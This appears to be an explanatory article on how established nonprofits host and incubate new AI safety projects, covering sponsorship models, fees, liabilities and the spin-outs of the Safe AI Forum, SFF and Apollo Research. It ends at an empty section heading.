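# Hosting new AI safety projects inside established nonprofits before they become independent

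## What does it mean for a nonprofit to host a new project?

Many organisations in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, began as projects inside an existing charity. This charity, called the host, receives the project's grants, employs its staff and is legally responsible for it. Some projects stay with their host for years, and some close. Others become independent through a spin-out, in which the host transfers the project's staff, money, contracts and other assets to a separate organisation.

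A new team needs a legal home because many funders will pay only a charity. In the United States, that usually means an organisation with 501(c)(3) status. These organisations are exempt from income tax, and donors can deduct their gifts to them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises the evaluation of grant applications for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and other donors, required nonprofit applicants in its 2026 round to have charity status or a host that has it. Individual researchers and teams with no legal entity could not apply without a host. Companies could apply if they were already incorporated and had a bank account, so a charity is not the only possible home.

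Staff also need an employer to run payroll, withhold taxes and sign contracts. A team can set up its own charity for this. The *Guidelines for Comprehensive Fiscal Sponsorship* from the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors, a US association of hosts, give the delay and paperwork of doing so as a main reason to join an existing charity.

### Sponsorship, incubation and paid support

Fiscal sponsorship is an agreement under which a charity receives and oversees money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. According to Convergence Analysis, an AI safety charity that hosts a handful of outside teams, the sponsor holds the funds, provides contracts, makes it possible to pay salaries and expenses, files the returns and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose. The sponsor doesn't have to advise on strategy. The arrangement can continue indefinitely, and the National Network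 of Fiscal Sponsors lists permanent infrastructure for projects among the goals for its members.

Incubation adds strategic help, and both sides expect it to end. Rethink Priorities, a research charity founded in 2018 that has hosted several AI projects, made this distinction when it launched its hosting programme, saying that each incubated project would either end or spin off after the incubation period.

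A team that buys operations support pays a provider for services such as bookkeeping, payroll or recruitment, but keeps its own legal entity and remains responsible for its own conduct. *Fiscal sponsorship, ops support, or incubation?*, a question two founders of an AI safety nonprofit posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists operations support as the best choice for speed and autonomy, incubation for low cost and meeting other founders, and sponsorship for long-term integration with an existing entity. The founders learned this from Impact Ops, which sells operations support, so the claim about speed calls for some caution. A provider may well register a new entity within a couple of weeks, as the founders were told, but registration does not confer charity status, whereas a sponsored project can raise tax-deductible money from the day the sponsor accepts it.

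The categories also overlap. Rethink Priorities offered sponsorship and operations support as a single package in *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*.

### The two common legal forms

*Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), a guide for new nonprofits from Northeastern University School of Law, identifies two forms of sponsorship as the most common. Lawyers call them Model A (comprehensive sponsorship) and Model C (the pre-approved grant relationship).

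Under Model A the project is a programme of the host, with no separate legal existence. The project's staff are the host's employees, and the host signs the project's contracts and leases. The host normally also owns the project's copyrights, contact lists and other intangible property, though the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors expects it to hold them only for the project's purpose. Founders can negotiate ownership. Under the terms in Superbloom's *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026), for example, the sponsor owns what a Model A project creates unless a written agreement says otherwise.

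A host is liable for a project's debts because it owns the project. According to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* post on charges, the host must pay any creditor the project cannot, and the creditor will ordinarily sue only the host, even if the host has tried to shift the debt to the project's leaders. The post also lists employment claims, workplace safety violations and infringement claims among the host's liabilities. Because the project's assets belong to the host, Northeastern University School of Law warns that the host's own financial difficulties can also damage the project.

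Founders may feel more independent than they are. Rethink Priorities tells outside applicants that founders "maintain autonomy and decision-making authority", while the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors treats the host's board as the ultimate governing body of every sponsored project. Both can be true, because a board can delegate the running of a project and still be responsible for it. But according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* post on the risks of being a sponsor, founders' contractual rights are typically limited to moving the project to another qualified charity or ending it.

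Under Model C, the project is a separate legal entity that hires its own people, handles its own tax reporting and bears its own liabilities. The host accepts donations for the project and passes them on as grants. According to the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' *Guidelines for Pre-Approved Grant Relationship Fiscal Sponsorship*, ownership of the work depends on the agreement and may be joint. The guidelines also recommend telling the project's vendors clearly, where needed, that the host will not cover the project's debts. The host controls only the money it still holds. It approves a proposal, signs a grant agreement and collects reports. Some hosts reimburse expenses instead of paying in advance.

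### Why the host must control the money

Neither form works if the host merely forwards donations. A donor can deduct a gift to a charity but not a gift to a private group, so the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) looks at who really controlled the money. In *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966), the IRS allowed donors to deduct gifts to a US charity that raised funds for a foreign charity's project, where the US charity had reviewed and approved the project as furthering its own purposes and had kept control and discretion over the contributions. An IRS training text on "conduit" organisations quotes John Edie's 1989 complaint that donors and charities "launder" gifts through a convenient "fiscal agent".

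Hosts have lost their charity status for failing to control project funds. IRS's *Determination Letter 201712014* (2017) revoked the status of a sponsor that often lacked discretion and control over the funds of its numerous projects and could not show that its payments had served only charitable purposes. The charity in IRS's *Determination Letter 201922038* (2019) had collected administrative fees while project managers or donors directed the money, some of which went to personal accounts and housing allowances. The host's approval rules, which a founder may find tiresome, make the arrangement lawful.

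### Following a $1,000,000 grant

Suppose a foundation awards $1,000,000 to a project that Rethink Priorities hosts under Model A. The foundation makes the grant to Rethink Priorities and names the project as the purpose. The money becomes restricted funds, which the host owns but may spend only on that purpose. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) uses the term "variance power" for the host's legal ownership of such funds and its ultimate authority over their use. Where Rethink Priorities has that power, it treats the project as one of its own programmes and includes the project's income and spending in its accounts.

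Then comes the fee. In Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, the charity gives fees that "typically start at 14%" and vary with the needs, complexity and scale of the project. It does not state there what the 14% applies to, and the answer changes the sum:

- If the host charges 14% of the grant it receives, the fee is $140,000 and the project has $860,000 to spend.
- If the host adds 14% to what the project spends, total spending must satisfy 1.14 × *x* = $1,000,000. The project then has about $877,193 and the fee is about $122,807.

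The difference is about $17,000, so a founder should settle which base the fee applies to before signing. Other hosts state theirs. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* sets the fee for projects that join after June 2026 at 15% of revenue under Model A and 10% under Model C. Northeastern University School of Law gives typical ranges of 10–15% for Model A and 4–9% for Model C, and notes that some sponsors charge on all revenue and others only on donations. Rethink Priorities' starting rate of 14% is therefore towards the top of the usual Model A range, but its listed services also include hiring rounds, visa applications and event planning, which a basic sponsor may not offer.

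Under Model A, this fee stays within the host. According to the Nonprofit Law Blog, the host moves money from the project's restricted fund to its own general fund, and the transfer does not count as new income.

The project never receives the remaining money as a lump sum either. Rethink Priorities pays the salaries and suppliers. It hires staff through its US or UK entities or, elsewhere, through an employer of record, a firm that employs people locally on another organisation's behalf. Unspent money stays on the host's balance sheet. At the end of 2024, Rethink Priorities held $6,559,376 for eight sponsored projects, 63% of all its donor-restricted net assets. This included $1,938,314 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and $1,364,883 for Epoch, which studies trends in AI. Although Rethink Priorities owned the money held for the eight projects, it subtracted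 all of it when calculating what it could spend on its general needs over the following year. A charity that breaks a donor's restriction may have to return the gift.

A Model C host that charged 4–9% of the same grant would keep $40,000 to $90,000 and pass on the rest. The project would then have to buy the payroll, accounting and insurance that a Model A host supplies, so the lower fee may not save it money.

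### Joining a host and growing inside one

Rethink Priorities distinguishes "external" projects, which outsiders lead and it hosts for a fee, from "internal" projects, which it incubates alongside its own research. Both kinds may have the same legal form, but an external team negotiates an agreement before it joins and can include exit terms. The leaders of an internal project are employees from the start, and may have to negotiate their exit with their employer after the project already has staff and funders.

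METR, which measures what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, grew inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that Paul Christiano ran to work on the theory of aligning AI with human intentions. In 2022 ARC hired Beth Barnes and incubated a team, ARC Evals, to explore independent evaluations of cutting-edge models, according to METR's announcement as excerpted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. Christiano kept working on the theory. The team announced the planned spin-out on 19 September 2023, and on 4 December it announced its new name, METR, and the end of its incubation. Its work had little in common with ARC's theoretical research, and that kind of difference is one reason a host and its project may separate without a quarrel.

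The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) evolved from a research group at Yale University, and its first home was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. When GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit, it thanked the Centre for Effective Altruism for "temporary fiscal sponsorship" and said it expected its more flexible structure to let it do more field-building. The break with Oxford was gradual. GovAI's acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still a research fellow at the institute and head of its AI governance team, and the new organisation worked from the same building. The institute had incubated GovAI, but a separate organisation sponsored it during its move from the university to independence.

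### How common hosting is

Nobody has a full count of hosted projects. Any 501(c)(3) charity can act as a fiscal sponsor, and US charities' annual tax return has no question about this, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is on the Rise* points out. For AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant recommendations offer a partial view because they list the receiving charity beside each project. The 2026 main round has 115 rows, not all of which concern AI.

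The table below covers six receiving charities: Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects; the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research groups among others; Epistea, a Czech organisation with a US arm; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong; and Convergent Research, which launches focused research organisations. The table counts rows of the SFF list, so a project listed twice is counted twice. It leaves out the two rows in which BERI and Lightcone receive general support for themselves. Epistea's Czech and US entities count as one host.

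| Receiving charity | Rows | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 6 | AI Safety Camp, AISafety Info (two rows), AISafety.com, Allelon, Gimbal |
| BERI | 6 | BERI-CLTC Collaboration, Conflict Superintelligence Institute, GreenEarth, ILINA Program, Oxford China Policy Lab, Existential Risk Laboratory |
| Epistea | 4 | Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, Groundless Alignment, Petr Salaba, Simplex |
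| MIRI | 2 | AI Impacts, Eisenstat Research Program |
| Lightcone | 2 | GD Research, Missing Measures |
| Convergent Research | 2 | Atlas Computing, Oath Technologies |

That makes 22 of 115 rows, or 19%. Including the two hosts' own grants would make it 24. The recommended sums range from $16,000 for Groundless Alignment to nearly $3 million for Oath Technologies, so larger projects are hosted too. Charities other than these six also receive money on behalf of others. Rethink Priorities does so for the Centre for AI Security and Access, and Convergence Analysis does so for a project called Modeling Cooperation. METR, GovAI and Epoch now receive grants through their own entities.

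Payment through another charity does not prove that a project is being incubated. The Existential Risk Laboratory belongs to an established institution, the University of Chicago, and the BERI-CLTC row is for BERI's own collaboration with another centre. A change of receiving charity also does not necessarily mean that a project has become independent. For example, the Agent Foundations Field Network's technical research was to receive its 2025 grant through Ashgro and its 2026 grant through the Beacon Institute for Global Catastrophic Risk.

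## How did three projects leave their hosts?

The Safe AI Forum left FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and became a charity. Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking left BERI and became a service that helps donors decide where to give. Apollo Research left Rethink Priorities and became a company. Most of the evidence about these departures comes from the organisations involved, and their announcements do not include the transfer agreements. Funders' grant lists offer a partial check on these accounts because they show who received the money.

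### The Safe AI Forum becomes a charity

The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China, Western countries and elsewhere to discuss extreme risks from AI. FAR.AI developed the first dialogue with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who went on to co-found the Forum. FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* lists three dialogues from the period when it hosted the project:

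- **Oxford, October 2023:** the participants called for global action on AI safety.
- **Beijing, March 2024:** they recommended "red lines" that AI development should not cross.
- **Venice, September 2024:** they described AI safety as a "global public good" and called for urgent cooperation.

The Forum was therefore running international meetings within months of joining its host, well before it had a charity of its own. The host wrote in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that both sides had always intended the arrangement to be temporary. The two teams started moving the Forum's activities only after it obtained 501(c)(3) status. This order makes a transfer easier, because a host can pass restricted funds to another charity with the same purpose. A team that leaves before it has charity status may need a second host to receive its money.

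FAR.AI gives two dates for the Forum's exit. Its page on the dialogues places the spin-out in the second half of 2024, while its announcement of 1 May 2025 describes the transfer as newly complete. Its profile *Fynn Heide* also gives 2025 as the year the Forum became independent.

The dates are compatible if the transfer took several months, and the grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supports this. In 2024 SFF recommended $580,000 for the Forum, with FAR.AI as the receiving charity, and $500,000 for the dialogues, payable to the Forum's own legal entity, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute. So the new entity could take money in 2024, while FAR.AI was still receiving some for the Forum. A conference biography, SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025), still described the Forum as sponsored by FAR.AI on 26 April 2025, five days before the announcement. Biographies are often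 out of date, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it fits a transfer that began in late 2024 and ended the following spring.

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, joined the Forum's board "in a personal capacity" to provide continuity and strategic guidance, and the two teams planned to stay in close contact. Directors must act in the interests of the organisation whose board they sit on, so Gleave does not represent FAR.AI there. He could still face a conflict if both organisations wanted the same grant. They had already drawn on the same funder, as SFF's 2024 round also recommended $383,000 for FAR.AI itself.

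The Packard Foundation has since awarded the Forum two twelve-month grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, according to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* page lists two more grants, totalling $1,167,513, from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The page doesn't date them, so they may come from the hosted period. The Packard grants show that the new charity could attract money from a large general foundation, although the foundation might just as readily have given the money to FAR.AI.

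FAR.AI's announcement does not specify how much money moved, how many employees changed employer, what fee the Forum had paid or who had owned the name of the dialogues. Nothing in it suggests a dispute, though a joint farewell would be unlikely to mention one.

### Tallinn's grantmaking leaves BERI

The mathematician Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017. Grantmaking was only part of its work. In July 2017, Open Philanthropy gave it $403,890 for core staff and its collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. On 25 September, BERI announced a grants programme, starting with $100,000 each for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. These dates come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a secondary source that relies largely on BERI's own updates.

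In December 2017 Tallinn gave the programme about $5 million, roughly twelve times the Open Philanthropy grant. BERI was soon making much larger awards, including $800,000 in January 2018 towards a permanent venue for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. BERI also set up a separate BERI Support Fund that month. According to Timelines Wiki, this increased oversight of grantmaking, but the compiler added "(how?)" to the entry.

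BERI then decided to give up the work. Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, reproduced its notice on 27 August 2019. BERI planned to hand over its part in Tallinn's grants to charities to one or more separate teams or processes. Critch would oversee the handover and would probably continue to advise Tallinn independently. By 9 September, Griffes had noticed that SFF was running some of this grantmaking. According to SFF's own history, its first money came from BERI's programme for grants to organisations, which Tallinn had funded and which gave SFF about $2 million in 2019.

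This departure was different from the Forum's. BERI kept its charity status and its university collaborations, and it continued to make individual grants connected with them. It handed over the job of choosing which organisations should receive Tallinn's donations, along with some starting money. Neither the notice nor SFF's history mentions employees or contracts moving to a new employer.

#### A fund that does not hold most of the money

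SFF calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it advises donors, who then decide where to give. It also has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an account from which a donor recommends grants but whose money the foundation legally owns. Because the foundation was already an established charity, SFF could begin work without setting up its own. In this respect, SFF replaced one host with another that had a much narrower role.

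The sources of the grants changed as SFF grew. In its list, the SFF account is the source of every grant in 2019. Tallinn appears as a direct source from the first half of 2020, and the SFF account does not appear as a source after the second half of that year. Some grants go through Survival and Flourishing Corp, a separate corporation whose employees develop the evaluation software and support the rounds.

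SFF requires nonprofit applicants to have charity status or a host. The rule dates from its early rounds, when SFF could make grants only to charities. SFF had just left its own host at that time, and the rule gave other projects a reason to seek one.

SFF chooses grants through what it calls the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes the steps:

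1. Evaluators, called Recommenders, estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. They adjust these estimates as they discuss the applications.
2. The donor makes a similar set of estimates about the value of letting each Recommender allocate money.
3. The software combines the estimates and simulates many ways of delegating the budget.
4. The donor can adjust the final amounts.

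Twelve Recommenders took part in 2025. The process relies on several people's judgement instead of a single grants officer's, but Tallinn still decided how much weight each Recommender had.

The table below adds up each year's rounds, using the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* for 2019 to 2024 and its later announcements for 2025 and 2026.

| Year | Rounds included | Total, $ million |
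|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Fourth quarter | 2.0 |
| 2020 | Two | 5.4 |
| 2021 | Two | 19.4 |
| 2022 | Two | 18.1 |
| 2023 | Two | 42.3 |
| 2024 | Main round and a round for AI hardware safeguards | 24.0 |
| 2025 | One, with three tracks | 34.9 |
| 2026 | Main round only | 63.6 |

The totals are not fully comparable. From the second half of 2023 onwards, they are the sums SFF expected donors to distribute, and some of the later money depends on recipients raising matching donations. The 2023 total includes $9.62 million that another programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised. The 2026 main round came to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of SFF's estimate of $14–28 million. It included money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as well as Tallinn.

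Growth on this scale shows that the function could survive outside BERI, but leaving BERI may not have caused the growth. The donors decided how much to give and could have given more through BERI.

#### The same people on both sides

After the hand-off, BERI began applying to the fund it had helped to start. By July 2022 it had received more than $1.6 million from SFF and more than $7 million from Tallinn, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* page. In the 2026 main round, SFF recommended $549,000 for BERI itself, in addition to money for projects that BERI hosts.

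The overlap in people led one reviewer of AI safety organisations to describe SFF as a donor-advised fund whose advisers were the members of BERI's board. Sawyer Bernath, who has run BERI since 2020, replied that this was wrong. SFF's two listed advisers were Critch and a colleague who had left BERI's board earlier that year, while the board consisted of Critch, Bernath and the colleague's replacement. Bernath wrote that he had never been involved in SFF's operations or its evaluation of grants, and that taking part would be "a major conflict of interest" because BERI receives a lot of money through SFF's rounds. He conceded that the mistake was easy to make, and the reviewer corrected the text.

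Bernath's reply answers the question about his own role, but it also confirms that Critch had roles at both BERI and SFF. Critch remains BERI's volunteer president, and SFF credits him with establishing the fund and co-developing the S-Process. SFF's list for the first half of 2021 also included $898,000 from Tallinn for Critch's work at Berkeley. SFF says that a regularly changing group of independent assessors makes its recommendations. This is a safeguard, but to judge how well it works, an outsider would also need to know who withdrew from which decisions.

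The notice that Griffes reproduced includes no reason for the hand-off, and SFF does not explain how its opening $2 million relates to what remained of Tallinn's earlier gifts.

### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research launched on 29 May 2023 with Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. Besides researching deception, it planned to audit the most advanced AI models as an outside party. In the launch post, *Announcing Apollo Research* (2023), the team wrote that it intended to leave Rethink Priorities after 6–12 months. It was still considering whether to become a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. The choice would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether Apollo could find a product that both made money and increased safety.

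Apollo in fact stayed for almost 32 months, and philanthropists paid for much of its early growth. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* grant entry shows that Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 for start-up costs in June 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* shows a later grant of $2,178,700. SFF's list shows another $643,000 in 2023 and $251,000 in 2024. The grants total about $4.6 million. SFF's list names Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity for the 2024 grant but names none for the 2023 grant, so that money may not have gone through Rethink Priorities.

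Apollo also asked the public for about $600,000 to hire new staff, in an appeal on the funding site Manifund titled *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*. On its donation page, Apollo told donors that their gifts were tax-deductible and would go to Rethink Priorities, which would assign all of the money to Apollo.

On 20 January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It argued that demand for its research and model evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. Apollo planned to continue its research and to build a separate product team, beginning with tools that monitor AI coding agents.

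#### Why the company had to buy its own research

A charity may not give its assets to a company for the owners' profit. US tax law forbids a 501(c)(3) organisation to let its earnings benefit insiders, and it limits the benefit that other private parties can receive. If someone with substantial influence over a charity obtains property from it for less than its value, that person owes a tax of 25% of the difference. The tax rises to 200% if they do not correct the transaction. State attorneys general can also sue to protect charitable assets.

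A charity may, however, sell an asset at a fair price. Suppose a valuer values a project's software and research tools at $1 million, and the new company pays the charity that amount for them. The charity must still use the cash for its charitable purposes, so the public has lost nothing if the valuation is right.

Apollo followed this route. It hired an external firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, then bought the property from "the non-profit entity" at the assessed value. It did not publish the price, the valuer's name or a list of what it bought. The announcement does not make clear whether the seller was Rethink Priorities or a separate nonprofit. Under comprehensive sponsorship, the host would normally have owned the property.

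Luthien, another AI safety organisation that was becoming a PBC, summarised the transaction as a payment of fair market value, but this is its reading of Apollo's announcement, not independent evidence. Research tools are hard to value because they rarely have a market price, and any valuation depends heavily on assumptions about future sales.

#### Did donations subsidise the company?

A donor might object that charitable money paid for more than the intellectual property Apollo bought. It also helped train a team, build a reputation and establish relationships with AI companies. Employees can take their experience to a new employer. So even if Apollo paid a fair price for the intellectual property, investors could still end up with something valuable that donors had financed.

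Apollo says it told philanthropic foundations that it might become a PBC and had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023. In its launch post, Apollo did name PBCs as an option and acknowledge that commercial work could create bad incentives. Foundations that read the post could have refused to give or asked for conditions. Small donors had less warning, since the donation page described the sponsor and the tax deduction but did not mention a possible conversion.

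Disclosure addresses the complaint that Apollo misled its funders, but not whether the nonprofit received enough. An outsider cannot judge that without knowing the price and the valuation. Donors may also have received what they paid for if the research they funded improved safety, regardless of who later profits from the tools.

#### Who protects the mission now?

Apollo has reserved two places on its board for "mission directors". They must be independent of the company and its funders, and they have a special mandate to put the mission before other considerations. When Apollo announced this, the board had three seats, and the third was for a mission director. The sixth seat will also be for one, once the board grows to that size. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project.

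On a full board of three or six, mission directors would hold a third of the seats. They would have access to the same information as the other directors and could raise objections, but they could not win a vote alone. Apollo did not describe a veto, though it said it was working on further governance mechanisms. Luthien's founders instead hold shares with seven times the usual voting rights. Its charter also provides for a mission director, but it had not yet appointed one. This arrangement protects the mission only while the founders remain committed to it.

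The PBC form adds some protection, because directors may weigh the public purpose against profit. In Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so former donors could not. Investors may also pay little attention to the form. In a comment on *The case for AGI safety products*, a post that accompanied Apollo's announcement, someone from the safety start-up Fulcrum Research wrote that no investor had seemed to care about its PBC status at the seed stage. The commenter believed that another start-up had had the same experience, but noted that this made only two cases.

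The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's own seed round, its first large sale of shares to investors. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it sought, but did not say how much it raised or what share of the company they received.

The future of the nonprofit was still undecided in January 2026. Apollo said the remaining funds would go towards the nonprofit's mission, for example by supporting the field of AI evaluations, research on scheming (AI models covertly pursuing their own goals) and work on the governance of loss-of-control risks. It did not say how much was left. Rethink Priorities had held about $1.9 million for Apollo at the end of 2024, more than a year before the announcement.

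Philanthropic support continued after the conversion. SFF's 2026 main round recommended a $315,000 grant to Apollo Research PBC, nearly all of it from Moskovitz. The stated purpose was Apollo's work on scheming and governance, separate from the company's products.

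## What does a host give a young project, and how good is the evidence?

Chris Akin, Apollo's chief operating officer, wrote in a testimonial for Rethink Priorities that hosting let the team launch "far more quickly than we could have on our own". Other hosted projects describe similar benefits, and it is usually easy to see how hosting would produce them. It is much harder to tell how large they are, because hosts collect and publish nearly all of the evidence.

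### An earlier start and access to funders

A hosted project can use its host's charity status immediately, while getting its own can take more than a year, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Primer* on fiscal sponsorship.

A host saves small projects less time. A commenter on *How to accelerate your new EA organization with fiscal sponsorship*, a post by an employee of Rethink Priorities' hosting team, pointed out that a US organisation expecting $50,000 or less can apply to the IRS on a shorter form. It may then get charity status in a few months without paying a host's fee.

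Even a few months can matter when a funder has a deadline. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) runs its main round once a year, and researchers who need a host must have an agreement with one before they apply. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, private foundations and donor-advised funds are the most common funders that pay only public charities.

A host may want evidence of funding before it takes on a project. In *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, Convergence Analysis asks for "strong funding prospects" and spending of at least $100,000 a year, and says it answers within two weeks of a first call. Rethink Priorities looks for projects that have funding or expect to receive it. A founder may therefore need a likely grant to get a host, even if they need the host to apply for that grant.

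Some funders will pay people who have no host. In August 2026 EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, launched the Transformative AI Fund and invited applications from individuals and new organisations. Its grants will typically be below $150,000, and it started with only about $1 million. A project that needs several salaries therefore has more reason to join a host for access to funders than a single researcher who needs a stipend.

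### Payroll, visas and founders' time

A host that already employs people in several countries can add a new team to its payroll. It can also sponsor work visas, which a founder may find hard to get without an established employer. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, credited Rethink Priorities with helping him keep his visa, hire quickly and offer competitive salaries. But Rethink Priorities tells applicants that it cannot guarantee the outcome of a visa application.

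Founders also save time because the host has specialists. The Rethink Priorities employee gives the example of a project that needs 2,000 hours of operations work a year, about one full-time job, split equally between compliance, finance, human resources and recruitment. Few people are good at all four. Four specialists may do the work better, and the employee guesses that they would need 5–15% fewer hours, but calls the figure speculative. A host that supplies all four also saves the founder from passing information between separate contractors.

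In return, the project has to use the host's systems, including an expenses platform that may suit it badly. A team can buy much of this expertise without a host, so the distinct benefit of hosting is an employer and a charity that already exist.

### Reputation and strategic advice

A funder or job applicant who has never heard of a project may know its host. The host can also introduce the founders to funders and to other teams it hosts. These benefits are plausible, but an outsider can rarely tell whether a funder supported a project because of its host or the host accepted the project because a funder was already interested.

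The evidence on strategic advice is mixed. FAR.AI wrote that the Safe AI Forum had benefited from its "institutional and strategic expertise", but did not describe any decision that its advice had changed. A more detailed record comes from Ben Snodin, in *Incubating AI x-risk projects*, who led a team at Rethink Priorities that tried to start projects from scratch. Between April and December 2023, the charity spent about 2.5 staff-years on this work:

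- The team listed around 300 ideas and seriously considered 19.
- It looked for founders for four of them.
- It expected to launch one external project, which would prepare university students for careers in US policy, with about $65,000 in starting money.
- It also ran one AI advocacy project itself.

Snodin estimated that five full-time staff with similar skills would launch roughly two projects a year. The team then moved away from incubation. Funding was scarcer than it had expected, strong founders were hard to find, and its members knew less about AI risk than about some other subjects. Several promising founders had asked for help unprompted, but the team could not offer them much. Snodin adds that the team did not try very hard.

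Snodin had little to gain from publishing these results, so they are more credible than a success story. They concern the hardest kind of incubation, in which the host starts with an idea and has to find someone to lead it. Advice may well help a team more if it already has a leader and a plan.

### A cheap way to stop

Under comprehensive sponsorship, a project that fails has no corporation to dissolve. The host ends the employment contracts, pays the remaining bills and deals with any unspent grants. Ashgro recommends sponsorship for projects that are or might be temporary. In *Announcing SparkWell*, Anti Entropy offers hosting for 6, 12 or 24 months so that teams can test an idea before forming their own organisation.

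Lara and Hoffman (2026) make the same case for the wider nonprofit sector in *Setting the record straight*, arguing that hosted projects can grow or wind down without building their own systems. Both run organisations that sponsor projects, and they give no figures for the cost of closing a project. Hosts tend to advertise the projects that flourished, so this benefit has the least published evidence, even though its mechanism is among the clearest.

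### What the host gains and spends

The host earns fees and gains some influence over which projects exist. When Rethink Priorities launched its hosting programme, it sought projects that shared its mission, especially "longtermist megaprojects", very large projects meant to benefit the distant future. A host can also share the credit. Marcus Davis, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, listed support for nine young initiatives, including Apollo, among the charity's achievements for 2025.

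That year Rethink Priorities expected its sponsored projects to spend $7,695,887 and the cost of supporting them to be $650,000, or 8.4% of that sum. Davis wrote that the projects' fees covered the programme's costs. A 14% fee on all that spending would have brought in about $1.08 million, but 14% is the usual starting rate for new projects, and older ones may pay less. The $650,000 may also be too low, because the charity's central operations budget includes some further support for the projects. The separation of Rethink Priorities from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which it had incubated, gave the same operations staff more work.

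Fees do not always cover all of a host's costs. Anti Entropy charges 7% and also received a grant from EA Funds to develop materials for its programme. Rethink Charity, a separate organisation from Rethink Priorities, decided to wind down its sponsorship programme in 2022 because it believed others could provide services that were as good or better at a comparable cost. If it was right, a project that one host turns away may lose little by joining another.

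### BERI's survey of the people it helped

BERI's survey of January 2022 is better evidence than a set of testimonials, because the replies were anonymous and BERI published the unfavourable ones. BERI wrote to 58 people, with at least one in each of its 14 university collaborations, and received 28 replies. It asked them to think about the projects it had helped and to estimate what would have happened without it. On average, they answered as follows:

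| What respondents estimated | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Would probably not have happened without BERI | 35% |
| Would have happened, but more slowly or with more of their own time or effort | 54% |
| BERI made slower or more difficult | 1% |

The first two figures leave 11% of projects that BERI presumably neither made possible nor sped up. Only 23 people answered the question about harm. Twenty-two of them put the share at zero and one put it at 20%, which gives the average of about 1%.

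In the comments, one respondent praised BERI for simplifying processes that were otherwise "incredibly painful or impossible", and another doubted they could have set up their organisation without it. On the negative side, one person thought the advice was about 90% good and sometimes wished they had followed their own intuition. Another lost BERI's support when they left an eligible organisation and had to move operations elsewhere.

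These are respondents' guesses about what would have happened without BERI's help. Someone grateful for quick help may underestimate their ability to find another way. The services were also free, according to the EA Forum page on BERI, so respondents did not have to weigh the help against a fee of 7% or 14%.

Thirty of the 58 people surveyed did not reply, and their answers could have changed the result substantially. The average answer to the first question was 35%, but it would have been 17% if all 30 had answered 0%, and 69% if they had all answered 100%. Neither extreme is likely, but busy or indifferent collaborators may have been less inclined to respond. BERI also favoured people it had helped recently when choosing whom to survey, and had worked with 47 of the 58 in 2021. The survey may therefore have missed people who stopped using BERI's services because they found them unhelpful.

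BERI acknowledges another weakness in the averages, which is that they give each person equal weight, however many projects that person had. Suppose one researcher had ten projects and needed BERI for one of them, while another had a single project and needed BERI for it. Their answers would be 10% and 100%, averaging 55%, but BERI would have been essential to only two of the 11 projects, or 18%.

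Most of these projects were also not young organisations on their way to independence. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, Sawyer Bernath (posting as sawyer, 2022) gave examples of BERI's help, such as hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice and paying contractors abroad. The university groups already had a legal home and turned to BERI when their universities' administration was too slow. A new team without a legal home might depend more on its host, though it might depend less on any particular host if it had several to choose from.

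The survey suggests that flexible administrative help probably sped up a good deal of university research. The larger share of projects fell into the "slower or harder" group, so even by the beneficiaries' own account, BERI more often sped up work than made it possible.

### Rethink Priorities' totals

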